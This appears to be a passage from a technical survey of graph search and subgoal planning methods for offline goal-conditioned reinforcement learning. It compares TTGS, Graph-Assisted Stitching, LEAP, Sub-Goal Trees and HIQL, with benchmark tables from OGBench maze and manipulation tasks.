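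The planner uses rewards instead of a specified goal state. It computes the value of every node, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm to plan a path to a high-value node, giving lower weights to edges that earn more reward. A network trained by imitation then chooses actions that lead to a node a little way along the path. On the largest ant mazes in D4RL, an older collection of offline datasets, the method scored 67 and 74 out of 100, compared with 40 and 48 for IQL, the algorithm on which GCIQL is based. Zhu and colleagues used the simulator to tune the settings and select the best saved networks, so these results are not entirely offline.

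They also changed the task without retraining any network. In a simulated kitchen, they rewarded the robot for skills that had not been rewarded before and recomputed the node values, which took less than a second. The success rate rose from 4% to 88% for turning on the top burner and from 1% to 70% for the bottom one, but only from 0% to 7% for opening a hinged cabinet.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that using only recorded edges may be a limitation when data are scarce. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) describes a compromise. Its graph contains every fifth frame of each recording, with directed edges between consecutive frames. It also connects each frame to up to ten near neighbours from anywhere in the data, if they are close enough in the representation of a trained world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The cutoff is based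 on the typical size of a single step in that representation, so it needs no tuning for each environment.

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses predicted distances for all its edges. It trains a network to place each state in a 32-dimensional space where the straight-line distance between two points approximates the number of steps between the states. Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so this space can't represent one-way routes accurately.

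Before building the graph, the method discards states from which the recorded robot made poor progress. For each state, it compares the directions in the learned space to two later states from the same recording, the first one at least a distance H away and the one exactly H steps later. If the robot was moving efficiently, the two directions should be nearly the same, so the method keeps the state only if the cosine of the angle between them is high, for example at least 0.9. In *antmaze-large-explore*, where the ant moves at random, only 2% of the 5 million states passed. Filtering raised the success rate there from 75% to 94%.

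The method then groups the remaining states into clusters, uses the average of each cluster as a node, and connects nodes that are at most H apart. The main text gives the cluster radius as H, but the pseudocode gives H/2, which makes more sense. With a radius of H, the initial cluster centres would all be more than H apart, so hardly any nodes would be close enough to connect.

Baek and colleagues also train a new low-level policy to suit the graph. During training, the subgoal is a state about H away in the same recording, and the policy receives only the direction to it in the learned space. When the agent runs, it heads for the node within H that gives the shortest total route to the goal.

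This method reached 88.3% success on *antmaze-giant-stitch*, compared with 1.0% for HIQL. Part of the difference came from the policy, which was also new. When Baek and colleagues trained the policy on random directions instead of directions to recorded states, success fell to 5.3%. In this maze, picking training subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead worked almost as well (86.0%) as picking them by learned distance, but it did much worse in a robot-arm task (17.6% against 73.6%).

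The filter removes inefficient states but not false edges. If the network wrongly places two nodes within H of each other, no later step removes the edge. In the Doom maze, Emmons and colleagues used a more direct check that needs no interaction. They compared up to 25 pairs of neighbouring frames from the two recordings and took the largest predicted distance. Two walls may look identical in one frame, but the frames just before and after often differ. This reduced the number of false shortcuts but didn't eliminate them.

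### How much the choice of nodes matters

The evidence on node selection is mixed. With the same number of nodes, Baek and colleagues' evenly spaced clusters beat both farthest-point sampling and K-means++, a standard clustering method, on every task they compared. Zhu and colleagues' fixed-radius merging beat ordinary K-means by 69 to 18 on one kitchen dataset, but K-means was slightly better in the two largest ant mazes. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates landmarks where the outcomes of actions diverge, rather than spacing them evenly.

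Opryshko and colleagues, who penalise long edges, found no statistically significant benefit from choosing nodes by clustering rather than random sampling. Their success rate kept rising as they increased the number of nodes from 125 to 8,000. Random sampling may be enough when the data cover the whole maze and the search already avoids doubtful edges.

A planner's success depends on which states the graph connects. Opryshko and colleagues tested a planner that connected each state to its k nearest neighbours by physical distance, ignoring walls. On *antmaze-giant-stitch*, k = 10 left no path to the goal in 60% of episodes, and the success rate was 29%. At k = 20 there was always a path, and success rose to 67%. At k = 50 success fell to 10%, as shortcuts through walls appeared. With the humanoid in the same maze, k = 10 was best, and increasing k to 20 cut the success rate from 59% to 19%.

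The table compares the five main methods. Its last column lists what each one trains besides an ordinary goal-conditioned policy and its distance estimates.

| Method | Nodes | Edge cost | Protection against false edges | Setting | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Visited states, spread far apart | Predicted steps | Length cap | Online | None |
| Emmons and colleagues | Visited states left after two-way merging | Predicted distance | Length cap, few neighbours, deletion after failed attempts | Online cleanup | Image encoder in some tasks |
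| Zhang and colleagues | Decoded cluster centres | Predicted steps | Length cap, temporary exclusion of a missed landmark | Online | Autoencoder, step predictor and cluster centres |
| Zhu and colleagues | Visited states outside one another's radius | Based on rewards | Recorded moves only | Offline | State and action encoders, action decoder, imitation policy |
| Baek and colleagues | Averages of clusters of efficient states | Distance in the learned space | Length cap | Offline | Distance network, new value function and policy |

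## How much does search add to a policy that is left unchanged?

Most of the planners described so far involved extra training. Baek and colleagues trained a new policy to go with their graph, and Emmons and colleagues let the agent practise on the edges of theirs. Measuring what search adds requires running the same policy with and without a planner and changing nothing else. Eysenbach and colleagues did this in simulated houses, but in the unseen houses the planner also had 1,000 observations that the policy alone could not use.

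Opryshko and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of this kind. Their method, Test-Time Graph Search (TTGS), freezes the weights of a trained policy and searches over states from that policy's training data, so the planner uses no information about the maze that wasn't available in training.

### One search per episode

TTGS builds its graph once for each dataset and policy, and reuses it for every goal.

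1. Sample 4,000 states at random from the dataset, which is 0.4% of a typical OGBench dataset.
2. Predict the distance for every ordered pair of states, about 16 million in all, by converting the policy's value function into steps.
3. Turn each predicted distance x into an edge cost, using a threshold τ.
4. At the start of an episode, find the sampled state nearest to the agent and the one nearest to the goal, and run Dijkstra's algorithm once between them.
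5. At every step, give the policy a waypoint from this path, or the final goal if that is within T steps.

The edge costs in step 3 replace the hard cap of earlier methods:

cost(x) = x if x < τ, and x · 1000^(x/τ) if x ≥ τ.

With τ = 10, a 9-step edge has a weight of 9, a 10-step edge has a weight of 10,000, and a 15-step edge has a weight of about 474,000. The search would therefore choose a 9,999-step detour made up of short edges over a single 10-step edge. Above the threshold, each additional step slightly more than doubles the weight, so if the path has to cross a gap in the data, the search will split the crossing into several medium-length edges wherever it can.

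The earlier example with four hops of 8, 9, 7 and 8 steps shows the advantage over a cap. A cap of 9 deleted the 9-step edge and left no route. With τ = 9, that edge remains with a weight of 9,000, and the full route has a total weight of 9,023. The direct edge, wrongly predicted to be 20 steps long, has a weight of about 93 million.

However, a false shortcut with a predicted length of 3 still adds only 3 to a path's total length. TTGS has no ensemble or cleanup to catch such an edge, so it depends on the value function rarely making this mistake.

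The subgoal rule in step 5 selects the farthest waypoint that the policy can be trusted to reach, which is the last one within T steps. If T is 24 and the next four waypoints are 7, 15, 22 and 31 steps away, the policy receives the third, and the fourth becomes available once the agent has moved closer. If no waypoint is within T, the policy receives the next one on the path. The planner also marks the agent's progress along the path and never moves the marker backwards, so an agent that stumbles doesn't have to revisit old waypoints. τ was 12 or 24 in most experiments, and T was always twice τ in the main results.

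All this takes little computing time. On one graphics processor, building the graph took 35 to 100 seconds, a search usually took less than a second, and choosing subgoals added about 1.5 milliseconds to each step.

### The same policy with and without search

Opryshko and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on OGBench, with 50 attempts at each start-goal pair and eight training runs per algorithm. GCIQL, QRL and HIQL are the baselines introduced earlier. SAW trains a single flat policy to act as it would if given a good subgoal, and OTA improves on HIQL by learning values over longer time steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, without and with search, for four of the algorithms on six of the hardest datasets.

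| Dataset | GCIQL | HIQL | SAW | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant-stitch | 0.0 → 98.0 | 0.0 → 80.9 | 6.8 → 82.3 | 42.9 → 86.8 |
| antmaze-giant-stitch | 0.0 → 32.7 | 1.4 → 78.6 | 0.0 → 36.8 | 35.2 → 71.0 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 0.2 → 0.2 | 4.4 → 78.1 | 0.0 → 79.8 | 81.6 → 88.8 |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 0.4 → 5.4 | 65.0 → 65.8 | 68.5 → 71.0 | 67.4 → 68.5 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-navigate | 0.7 → 0.5 | 16.0 → 85.3 | 40.4 → 79.0 | 89.1 → 92.8 |
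| visual-antmaze-giant-stitch | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 32.2 | 0.0 → 31.0 | 2.2 → 35.2 |

In GCIQL's first and most striking result, a policy that never crossed the giant point maze on its own did so in 98% of attempts when it received a series of nearby goals, so it already had the skill it needed and lacked only the route.

Search helped most when the recordings contained only short trips. After training on these, HIQL almost never got the ant through the giant maze by itself. With search, it succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% after training on long journeys. HIQL already has an upper level that proposes subgoals, so searching over recorded states evidently produced better subgoals on the short-trip data.

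Search also adds less when the learning algorithm produces a stronger policy. OTA gets the humanoid through the giant maze in 81.6% of attempts without search, and search adds only 7 percentage points, because OTA's better training had already achieved most of what search achieved for HIQL.

The way Opryshko and colleagues chose τ and T is a weakness of the design. For most algorithms they tried one or two settings per dataset, looked at the resulting paths, tested the promising settings with one training run and kept the best. This gives TTGS a small advantage over the unaided policies, which used default settings, and means the procedure wasn't purely offline. For SAW, however, they used τ = 24 and T = 48 throughout. Its success rates still rose by 37 to 80 points on the three giant stitch datasets in which the agent receives numbers rather than images, so tuning can't account for gains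 of this size.

### Where search made things worse

In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments on *antmaze-medium-stitch*, adding TTGS search lowered QRL's success rate from 62.0% to 40.1%. Each figure has a standard deviation of 9.4 points across eight training runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This contradicts their claim that, when conditions are unfavourable, TTGS falls back to the original policy's behaviour without degrading performance.

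The full results contain 95 comparisons on mazes with numerical observations, covering 19 datasets and five algorithms. Search raised the average success rate in 77 of them, left it unchanged in 8 and lowered it in 10. Apart from the 22-point drop, no drop exceeded 5 points. QRL accounts for half of the drops, although it also gained a lot from search on the giant point and ant mazes.

The fallback works only when the data contain no useful states between the start and the goal. The lowest-weight path may then be a single long edge, and the policy heads for a state close to the goal, much as it would without search. But when the graph contains a chain of short hops, TTGS always follows it, without checking whether the policy would do better going straight to the goal. A policy that can cross a medium maze by itself may lose time or get stuck on the way to a waypoint it didn't need. Opryshko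 and colleagues don't discuss the drop, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Comparison with planners that need training

If search alone can do this much, the training that other planners require might be unnecessary. Opryshko and colleagues compared TTGS with two of these planners. One was Graph-Assisted Stitching, which needs a distance network and a low-level policy that Baek and colleagues train specifically for it.

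The other was CompDiffuser, which plans without a graph. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps, to generate short pieces of trajectory. To plan a long route, the model generates several overlapping pieces at once, adjusting each piece at every step to fit its neighbours. The first piece must begin at the agent and the last must end at the goal. A second network then chooses actions to follow the merged route.

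In the table below, the first three columns show each method with its usual settings. For the last two, Opryshko and colleagues used settings chosen for the ant on every body. TTGS runs on top of HIQL throughout.

| Dataset | TTGS | Graph-Assisted Stitching | CompDiffuser | TTGS, ant settings | Graph-Assisted Stitching, ant settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant-stitch | 81 | – | 68 | 73 | 0 |
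| antmaze-giant-stitch | 79 | 86 | 65 | 48 | 86 |
| antmaze-large-explore | 27 | 91 | 27 | 60 | 91 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 78 | 82 | 67 | 69 | 8 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-navigate | 85 | 86 | – | 78 | 14 |

With its usual settings, Graph-Assisted Stitching outperforms HIQL with TTGS on every dataset where both have a result. The margin is small except on *antmaze-large-explore*, where the data records an ant moving at random. But extra training isn't always better, because OTA with TTGS reached 88.8% on *humanoidmaze-giant-stitch*.

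Graph-Assisted Stitching almost completely fails on the other two bodies when it uses the ant's settings. Its main setting is H, the distance between landmarks, which also determines the subgoals used to train the policy. Results for the ant itself are not very sensitive to H. In tests by Baek and colleagues, values from 4 to 16 gave success rates between 69% and 88% on *antmaze-giant-stitch*. But if H is wrong for a new body, the policy needs retraining, whereas τ and T can be changed in seconds.

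The CompDiffuser figures come from another group's experiments, with five training runs and 20 attempts per start-goal pair. Luo and colleagues list a success rate of 21% for unaided HIQL on *antmaze-giant-stitch*, compared with 1.4% in the TTGS experiments. Because the two groups' figures for the same baseline differ by about 20 points, the 14-point gap between their planners is weak evidence that either planner is better.

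The TTGS results also contain unexplained differences. On *antmaze-large-explore*, HIQL used τ = 24 and T = 48 in both TTGS columns, yet the success rates are 27% and 60%, with standard deviations of 34 and 26 points. On *antmaze-giant-stitch*, a separate test of the same two settings gave 19% instead of 48%. Opryshko and colleagues attribute some of the variation to OGBench randomising the exact start and goal positions in every episode. This randomness should largely average out over so many attempts, so the trained policies probably differed too.

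### Which parts of the planner matter

The soft penalty matters most on stitch datasets. Opryshko and colleagues compared it with a hard cap at the same τ and recorded how often the cap left no path from start to goal.

| Dataset | Soft penalty | Hard cap | Episodes with no path under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant-stitch | 81 | 66 | 25% |
| antmaze-giant-stitch | 79 | 2 | 99% |
| humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 78 | 14 | 84% |
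| antmaze-giant-navigate | 66 | 67 | 11% |
| humanoidmaze-giant-navigate | 85 | 57 | 47% |

On *antmaze-giant-stitch*, the capped graph was almost always disconnected, and the ant did no better than without a planner. The comparison is somewhat biased against the cap, because the values of τ had been chosen with the soft penalty and a longer cap would have kept more of the graph connected. Still, a cap can easily fail when the data consist of short, separate trips. Removing the penalty altogether also did much worse on these datasets, because the search could then return long edges that the policy had failed to follow.

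The rule for choosing subgoals also matters. When the planner always gave the policy the next waypoint, success fell, especially in the giant point maze. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that very close subgoals interfere with movements the policy can manage by itself. Subgoals too far away are worse. With HIQL on *antmaze-giant-stitch*, success was 78.6% at τ = 12 and T = 24 but only 1.1% when both were four times as large. The humanoid was much less sensitive, with success rates of 52% to 80% over the same range of settings.

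The learned distance mattered less than one might expect. Opryshko and colleagues replaced it with the straight-line distance between body positions, divided by the average length of a step in the data. This measure ignores walls, but HIQL with search still reached 83.0% on *pointmaze-giant-stitch* (80.9% with the learned distance), 60.2% on *antmaze-giant-stitch* (78.6%) and 72.6% on *humanoidmaze-giant-stitch* (78.1%).

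Straight-line distances can work because every node is a position the agent visited in the recorded data. If hops are shorter than the walls are thick, a chain of them can't cross a wall and has to follow the corridors. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from dividing the trip into short stretches between recorded states, and any distance that is roughly right at close range is enough. The learned distance has the practical advantage of also working with images, where the agent's position can't be read off directly. It was also safer, since search with straight-line distances lowered HIQL's success on *antmaze-giant-navigate* from 65.0% to 60.8%.

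Even a fairly sparse graph was useful. With only 125 nodes, HIQL's success on *antmaze-giant-stitch* rose from 1.6% to 29%. It reached 54% with 1,000 nodes, 77% with 4,000 and 81% with 8,000. The humanoid needed more nodes, and reached only 10% with 125. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 nodes made the graph take almost four times as long to build, but raised success by only 2 to 5 points.

Replanning during the episode mostly didn't help. The planner ran a new search whenever the agent was more than 2T steps from its subgoal, at most once every 50 steps. On *humanoidmaze-giant-stitch*, it replanned in 98% of episodes, and success fell from 78% to 33%. Opryshko and colleagues think that frequent changes of route made the agent go back and forth. The only apparent improvement was on *antmaze-large-explore*, where success rose from 26% to 50%. The planner replanned in only 7% of those episodes, so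 replanning can account for at most 7 of the 24 points, and the rest must be random variation.

CompDiffuser, by contrast, needs to replan. In the giant ant maze, Luo and colleagues measured 27% success when the ant followed a single generated route and 65% when the model could generate a new one after the ant strayed. TTGS copes with small detours without replanning because it chooses a new waypoint from the original path at every step.

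### When search has little to offer

On manipulation tasks, TTGS added between 0 and 2 percentage points to GCIQL, the strongest of the OGBench baselines there.

| Dataset | GCIQL | GCIQL with TTGS |
|---|---|---|
| scene-play (drawer, window, cube and button locks) | 50 | 52 |
| cube-triple-play (three cubes) | 4 | 4 |
| puzzle-4x5-play (20 buttons) | 12 | 13 |
| puzzle-4x6-play (24 buttons) | 10 | 10 |

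Opryshko and colleagues attribute the difference between the maze and manipulation results to the data. They plotted recorded states by their predicted distance from the start and to the goal. In the mazes, the states formed a continuous band from start to goal. In the manipulation tasks, they clustered far from both, so the search had no intermediate states to use as subgoals.

Missing data can't be the only explanation, however, because these distances come from the value function. In experiments by Baek and colleagues on the same *scene-play* dataset, Graph-Assisted Stitching reached 73.6% and GCIQL about 50%. The dataset evidently contains states that a graph can use, at least with a distance and a policy trained for the purpose. Opryshko and colleagues also suggest that better value learning might reveal useful states already in the data.

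They also propose a way to predict, without running the agent, whether search can help. The *largest hop ratio* is

ρ = (longest predicted hop on the planned path) / (predicted distance straight from start to goal),

where the hops include the first one onto the path and the last one to the goal. If the four-hop example has a predicted direct distance of 32 steps, ρ is 9/32, or about 0.28. A ratio near 1 means that the plan leaves the policy with a hop almost as long as the original task.

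| Dataset | ρ | Gain for GCIQL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant-stitch | 0.04 | 98.0 |
| antmaze-giant-stitch | 0.08 | 32.7 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 0.11 | 0.0 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-stitch | 0.14 | 6.2 |
| antmaze-medium-stitch | 0.21 | 23.5 |
| pointmaze-medium-stitch | 0.22 | 25.8 |
| scene-play | 0.46 | 2 |
| cube-triple-play | 0.47 | 0 |
| puzzle-4x6-play | 0.62 | 0 |

A threshold of about 0.4 separates the mazes from the manipulation tasks. Nine datasets and one algorithm are too few to establish a general rule, and the ratio may only reflect the difference between walking and handling objects. The ratio also relies on the same predictions as the plan, so a path through a wall would get an excellent score if the value function predicted that the crossing takes 3 steps.

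*humanoidmaze-giant-stitch* is the clearest exception. The ratio is low, but search added nothing because GCIQL's humanoid often fails to reach even nearby goals. HIQL and SAW walk well enough, and with search they succeeded in almost 80% of attempts in the same maze. Opryshko and colleagues found that failed attempts in general were usually caused by the policy getting stuck or overshooting near a subgoal, rather than by an impossible route.

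### Adjusting the policy instead

If the policy's execution is the weak point, run-time computation might be better used to improve the policy. GC-TTT, the method in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026), does this by briefly retraining the policy during the episode on the parts of the original dataset most useful for the current goal.

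The method first finds recorded stretches that begin close to the agent's present state. It then scores each stretch, s₁ to s_H, by

R(s₁, g) + γR(s₂, g) + … + γ^(H−2) R(s_(H−1), g) + γ^(H−1) V(s_H, g),

where the reward R is −1 for every step away from the goal. Ignoring discounting, a stretch that takes 50 steps and ends 100 steps from the goal scores about −150. One that takes 50 steps and ends 180 steps away scores about −230. GC-TTT keeps only the best-scoring stretches and trains the policy on them for 50 to 200 small updates, with the agent's actual goal as the goal input. After another 100 or 200 steps in the environment, it restores the original weights and repeats the process from the new state.

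The selected stretches need to be both nearby and high-scoring. Training on random data didn't help, and selecting for only one of these properties helped little. Larger networks that used the same amount of computation at run time didn't significantly improve performance either.

Bagatella and colleagues tested only the medium mazes and a single-cube task. Some of their datasets and algorithms match those of Opryshko and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after applying each method.

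| Dataset and algorithm | Search (TTGS) | Fine-tuning (GC-TTT) |
|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-medium-stitch, GCIQL | 18 → 44 | 21 → 38 |
| antmaze-medium-stitch, GCIQL | 30 → 53 | 24 → 68 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-stitch, GCIQL | 14 → 20 | 10 → 49 |
| pointmaze-medium-stitch, QRL | 76 → 93 | 72 → 83 |
| antmaze-medium-stitch, QRL | 62 → 40 | 62 → 74 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-stitch, QRL | 19 → 14 | 18 → 26 |

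The two groups used different numbers of goals and training runs, but their starting points are close. Search helped more than fine-tuning for the point, which is easy to steer and mainly needs a route, but less for the ant and the humanoid, whose movements are themselves difficult. Fine-tuning even improved QRL on the dataset where search did the most harm. A planner can only choose which goals to give the policy, as Bagatella and colleagues note, so it can't produce movements that the policy can't already make for some goal.

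Fine-tuning may be less suited to the giant mazes. In the medium ant maze, it worked poorly when the policy went more than 200 steps between updates, because the value estimates used to select data were inaccurate over longer distances. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that TTGS performs strongly in larger mazes. Fine-tuning also didn't help GCIQL or SAW with the single cube. It takes longer too, at about 70 seconds for a 1,000-step episode, though that still averages more than ten actions per second.

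They object that TTGS doesn't scale, because the number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the dataset. That applies to a graph containing every state, but TTGS samples a fixed number of states however large the dataset is. The ant's results better support their other objection, that TTGS's threshold may be hard to tune. They suggest combining the methods, using search to choose the route and fine-tuning to improve the policy's movements along it.

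*Meta-GC-TTT* (2026) moves some of this adaptation into the original training. It runs the whole procedure on start-goal pairs from the dataset and adjusts the initial weights so that the policy performs well after fine-tuning. On OGBench's maze tasks, this made adaptation three to five times more efficient and improved the policy even before fine-tuning.

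## How can subgoals be optimised or predicted without a graph?

The planners described so far choose subgoals from a fixed set of nodes. A planner can also treat a subgoal as a variable and compare many candidate values for it while the agent runs, which is still explicit planning. In *amortised planning*, a network instead learns to output the subgoal that a search would have found, so the agent does not need to compare candidates at run time.

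### Optimising a whole sequence

LEAP, which Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, compares complete sequences of subgoals. Its value function has a time limit as a third input. V(s, g, t) is minus the distance that will remain if the policy starts at s and heads for g for t steps, so a value of zero means that it arrives in time. LEAP divides the available time equally among the legs of the plan and computes one value for each leg:

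V(s, g₁, t₁), V(g₁, g₂, t₂), …, V(g_K, g, t_(K+1)).

It then looks for the K subgoals that minimise the largest shortfall. Suppose one plan has shortfalls of 0, 0, 0 and 4 units on its four legs, and another has 1.5 on every leg. The first has the smaller total (4 against 6), but the policy ends far from its last target. Minimising the largest shortfall favours the second plan, and Nasiriany and colleagues found that this worked better than minimising the total.

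When the subgoals are camera images, even three small ones contain more than 10,000 numbers, and almost every setting of those numbers is noise. LEAP therefore searches over the 16-number codes of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder whose training makes the codes follow a standard normal distribution p. Codes near the centre decode to realistic images. The full objective to minimise is

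L(z₁, …, z_K) = (largest shortfall on any leg) − λ Σ log p(z_k),

where the code z_k decodes to the subgoal g_k. For a standard normal distribution, −log p(z) is half the squared length of z plus a constant, so the second term simply penalises codes far from the centre. Raising λ makes the subgoals more realistic but leaves larger shortfalls.

LEAP optimises its subgoals with the *cross-entropy method*. It draws 1,000 subgoal sequences from a normal distribution, scores them all, fits a new normal distribution to the best 5% and repeats this for 15 rounds. Each plan is the best of about 15,000 candidates. After each leg, LEAP plans again with one fewer subgoal.

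In one test of LEAP, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. Policies without a planner tended to move the hand and ignore the puck. With three subgoals 25 steps apart, LEAP got the puck to within 10 cm of its target after 400,000 steps of training. The next best method, a similar policy trained to cover all 100 steps, needed five times as much data. LEAP was also the only method to get an ant around a long wall, using 11 subgoals and half a million candidate plans per search. But for that task, the autoencoder learned from examples of the ant in valid positions in the maze, which gave the planner information about where the walls were.

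When Nasiriany and colleagues let the optimiser change pixels directly, it found meaningless images with high predicted values, and the agent did far worse. In a graph of stored observations, only the edges can be wrong, but an optimiser that generates subgoals can also exploit errors in the value function at states that don't exist.

### Splitting the task in half

LEAP fixes the number of subgoals in advance and optimises them together. Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Goal Trees*, choose the middle subgoal first and then split each half in the same way. Their method rests on a series of cost functions:

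V₀(s, s′) = c(s, s′)

V_k(s, s′) = min over m of [V_(k−1)(s, m) + V_(k−1)(m, s′)]

Here c is the cost of a single step, which is infinite if no single action leads from s to s′. Each further function doubles the range, so V_k gives the cost of the cheapest route of at most 2^k steps. A task of 16 steps needs four levels of splitting:

| Level | Subgoals chosen | Function used | Segments that remain |
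|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₈ | V₃ | 2 of 8 steps |
| 2 | s₄, s₁₂ | V₂ | 4 of 4 steps |
| 3 | s₂, s₆, s₁₀, s₁₄ | V₁ | 8 of 2 steps |
| 4 | s₁, s₃, s₅, …, s₁₅ | V₀ | 16 of 1 step |

The planner still chooses 15 intermediate states, but the choices within a level don't depend on one another, so it can make them in parallel. A planner working forwards would make 16 choices one after another.

Splitting also limits how errors build up. If each cost function adds an error of at most ε, the resulting route for an N-step task has a cost at most 4N log₂(N) ε above the best route's. For step-by-step planning, the bound grows with N². At 1,024 steps, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 10,000ε for splitting and 1,000,000ε for step-by-step planning. These are worst cases, and the proof assumes that actions have predictable outcomes.

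Jurgenson and colleagues tried both explicit and amortised versions. The explicit version planned paths for a point moving among obstacles, comparing 2,500 possible midpoints at every split. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy stopped 0.58 units from the goal on average. Following the subgoals reduced this distance to 0.29 units, but collisions rose from 2% to 6%.

A similar grid for a robot arm with seven joints would contain about 780 billion midpoints, so for the arm, a separate network was trained at each level to output the midpoint directly. The arm succeeded in reaching around a wall 90% of the time with one subgoal and 97% with three or seven. With a network that predicted the subgoals in order from the start, the success rate fell from 68% with one subgoal to 49% with seven. However, the simulator moved the arm to the exact start of each segment before testing it. On a real arm,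 a small miss on one segment could make the next one fail.

Divide-and-conquer tree search also splits tasks at a midpoint, but it uses a network to decide which midpoints are worth comparing. Parascandolo, Buesing and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning*. The score of a plan is the product of the policy's chances of success on its legs:

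v(s, g₁) · v(g₁, g₂) · … · v(g_K, g).

If the policy has a 5% chance of reaching a goal directly but a 60% chance on each half of the route, adding the midpoint raises the score to 36%. If splitting both halves again gives four legs with a 90% chance each, the score rises to 66%. This scoring needs no cap on edge length, because a long direct trip gets a low score if the policy is likely to fail on it.

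Each task in the search is a pair of states (s, s″). The search either leaves the task whole or picks a midpoint s′, which creates two smaller tasks. It picks the option with the highest value of

V(s, s′) · V(s′, s″) + c · p(s′ | s, s″) · √N(s, s″) / (1 + N(s, s′, s″)).

V is the estimate of the best achievable chance of success, N counts earlier visits, p is the output of the proposal network and c is a constant. The first term favours midpoints with high estimated success so far. The second favours midpoints that the proposal network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new task, it starts from the higher of the policy's own chance of success and a second network's estimate of the chance achievable with planning. It then multiplies the results for the two halves and passes the product back up the tree.

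Parascandolo and colleagues tested this on newly generated mazes of 21 × 21 cells, with the layout given to the networks. The search could look up only 200 success probabilities per maze, whereas an exhaustive planner might need more than 100,000. With untrained networks it solved fewer than 2% of the mazes, so at this budget the search depends entirely on good proposals. After training it did well, and a search that built plans forward from the start needed 5 to 10 times as many training episodes to match it.

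The same planner also guided a simulated ant that could walk straight towards a target but couldn't see walls. Here the forward search failed to learn at all. It placed subgoals too close together, even in corridors that the ant could cross unaided.

Parascandolo and colleagues warn that a planner is likely to exploit overoptimistic estimates. When they first trained the second network on the search's results, its predictions became too optimistic, so they had to switch to more conservative training targets.

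### Predicting the subgoal in one pass

HIQL makes no comparison at run time. Its upper network outputs a single subgoal, and its lower network outputs an action towards it. Both learn from one value function, which Park and colleagues train by minimising the average over the data of

L_τ( r(s, g) + γV̄(s′, g) − V(s, g) ), with L_τ(x) = |τ − 1(x < 0)| · x².

Here s′ is the next recorded state, V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V, and 1(x < 0) equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Without the factor in front of x², V would converge to the average outcome in the data. With τ above 0.5, the loss gives more weight to better-than-expected outcomes. Suppose half the recordings passing through a state lead to a target of −10 and half to −20. The average is −15, but at τ = 0.9 the loss is smallest at −11, close to the better outcome.

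The upper network learns by imitating recorded states k steps ahead, and the lower network by imitating recorded actions. They maximise the averages of

exp(β[V(s_(t+k), g) − V(s_t, g)]) · log π_high(s_(t+k) | s_t, g) and

exp(β[V(s_(t+1), s_(t+k)) − V(s_t, s_(t+k))]) · log π_low(a_t | s_t, s_(t+k)).

The exponential gives more weight to examples with more progress toward the goal. At β = 0.1, ignoring discounting, a recorded stretch that ends 20 steps closer to the goal gets about 4.5 times the weight of one that ends 5 steps closer. In practice, the upper network outputs a short code for the subgoal, taken from a layer inside the value network, so it doesn't have to generate an image.

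The benefit of a nearer subgoal shows up in the earlier example of an agent on a line, where a flat policy 100 steps from the goal went the wrong way 44% of the time. That policy compares squares whose values differ by only 2. HIQL's upper network compares states k steps to either side, whose values differ by 2k, while the errors stay about the same size. The lower network still compares neighbouring squares, but its goal is only k steps away, so the errors are much smaller. The chance of a wrong move is at most

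Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1))).

For T = 100 and k = 10, each term is about 8%, which gives a bound of 16%. At k = 2 or k = 50, the bound is 39%. The upper network still has to solve almost the original problem when subgoals are very near, and the lower network does when they are very distant.

This calculation assumes that errors at different states are independent, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. A smooth network tends to make similar errors at neighbouring states, and these errors partly cancel when the agent compares the states, so the flat policy may do better than the formula predicts. Park and colleagues also measured accuracy directly in image-based mazes that the agent hadn't seen in training. For goals at least 50 steps away, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time and a flat policy 48%.

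In one of the D4RL ant mazes, HIQL succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the flat policy. A two-level policy that imitated the data without any value function reached 64%, so some of the gain came from using subgoals. HIQL's value function and upper network can also learn from recordings without actions, such as video. With action labels on only a quarter of the recordings, success stayed at about 88% in this maze but fell from 53% to 38% in a larger one.

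Subgoals can also help when they are used only during training. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) score 32 visited states every 25 steps during data collection and send the agent towards the best one. The finished policy is given the final goal instead. Across nine tasks, the agent learned to reach the goal at least occasionally in all 45 training runs with subgoals and in 38 of 45 without them. But in an open room, where the agent can always go straight to the goal, subgoals lowered its average success rate during training from 97% to 87%.

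### Shortening the horizon of the values

HIQL's upper network still learns from long-range values, which are the least reliable. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They kept HIQL's lower network and replaced the upper one with an oracle that always gave the next maze cell on the shortest route. On many of the hard OGBench mazes they chose, HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on its own and about 90% with the oracle. The ant and the humanoid could already walk well enough, so the failures came from the predicted subgoals.

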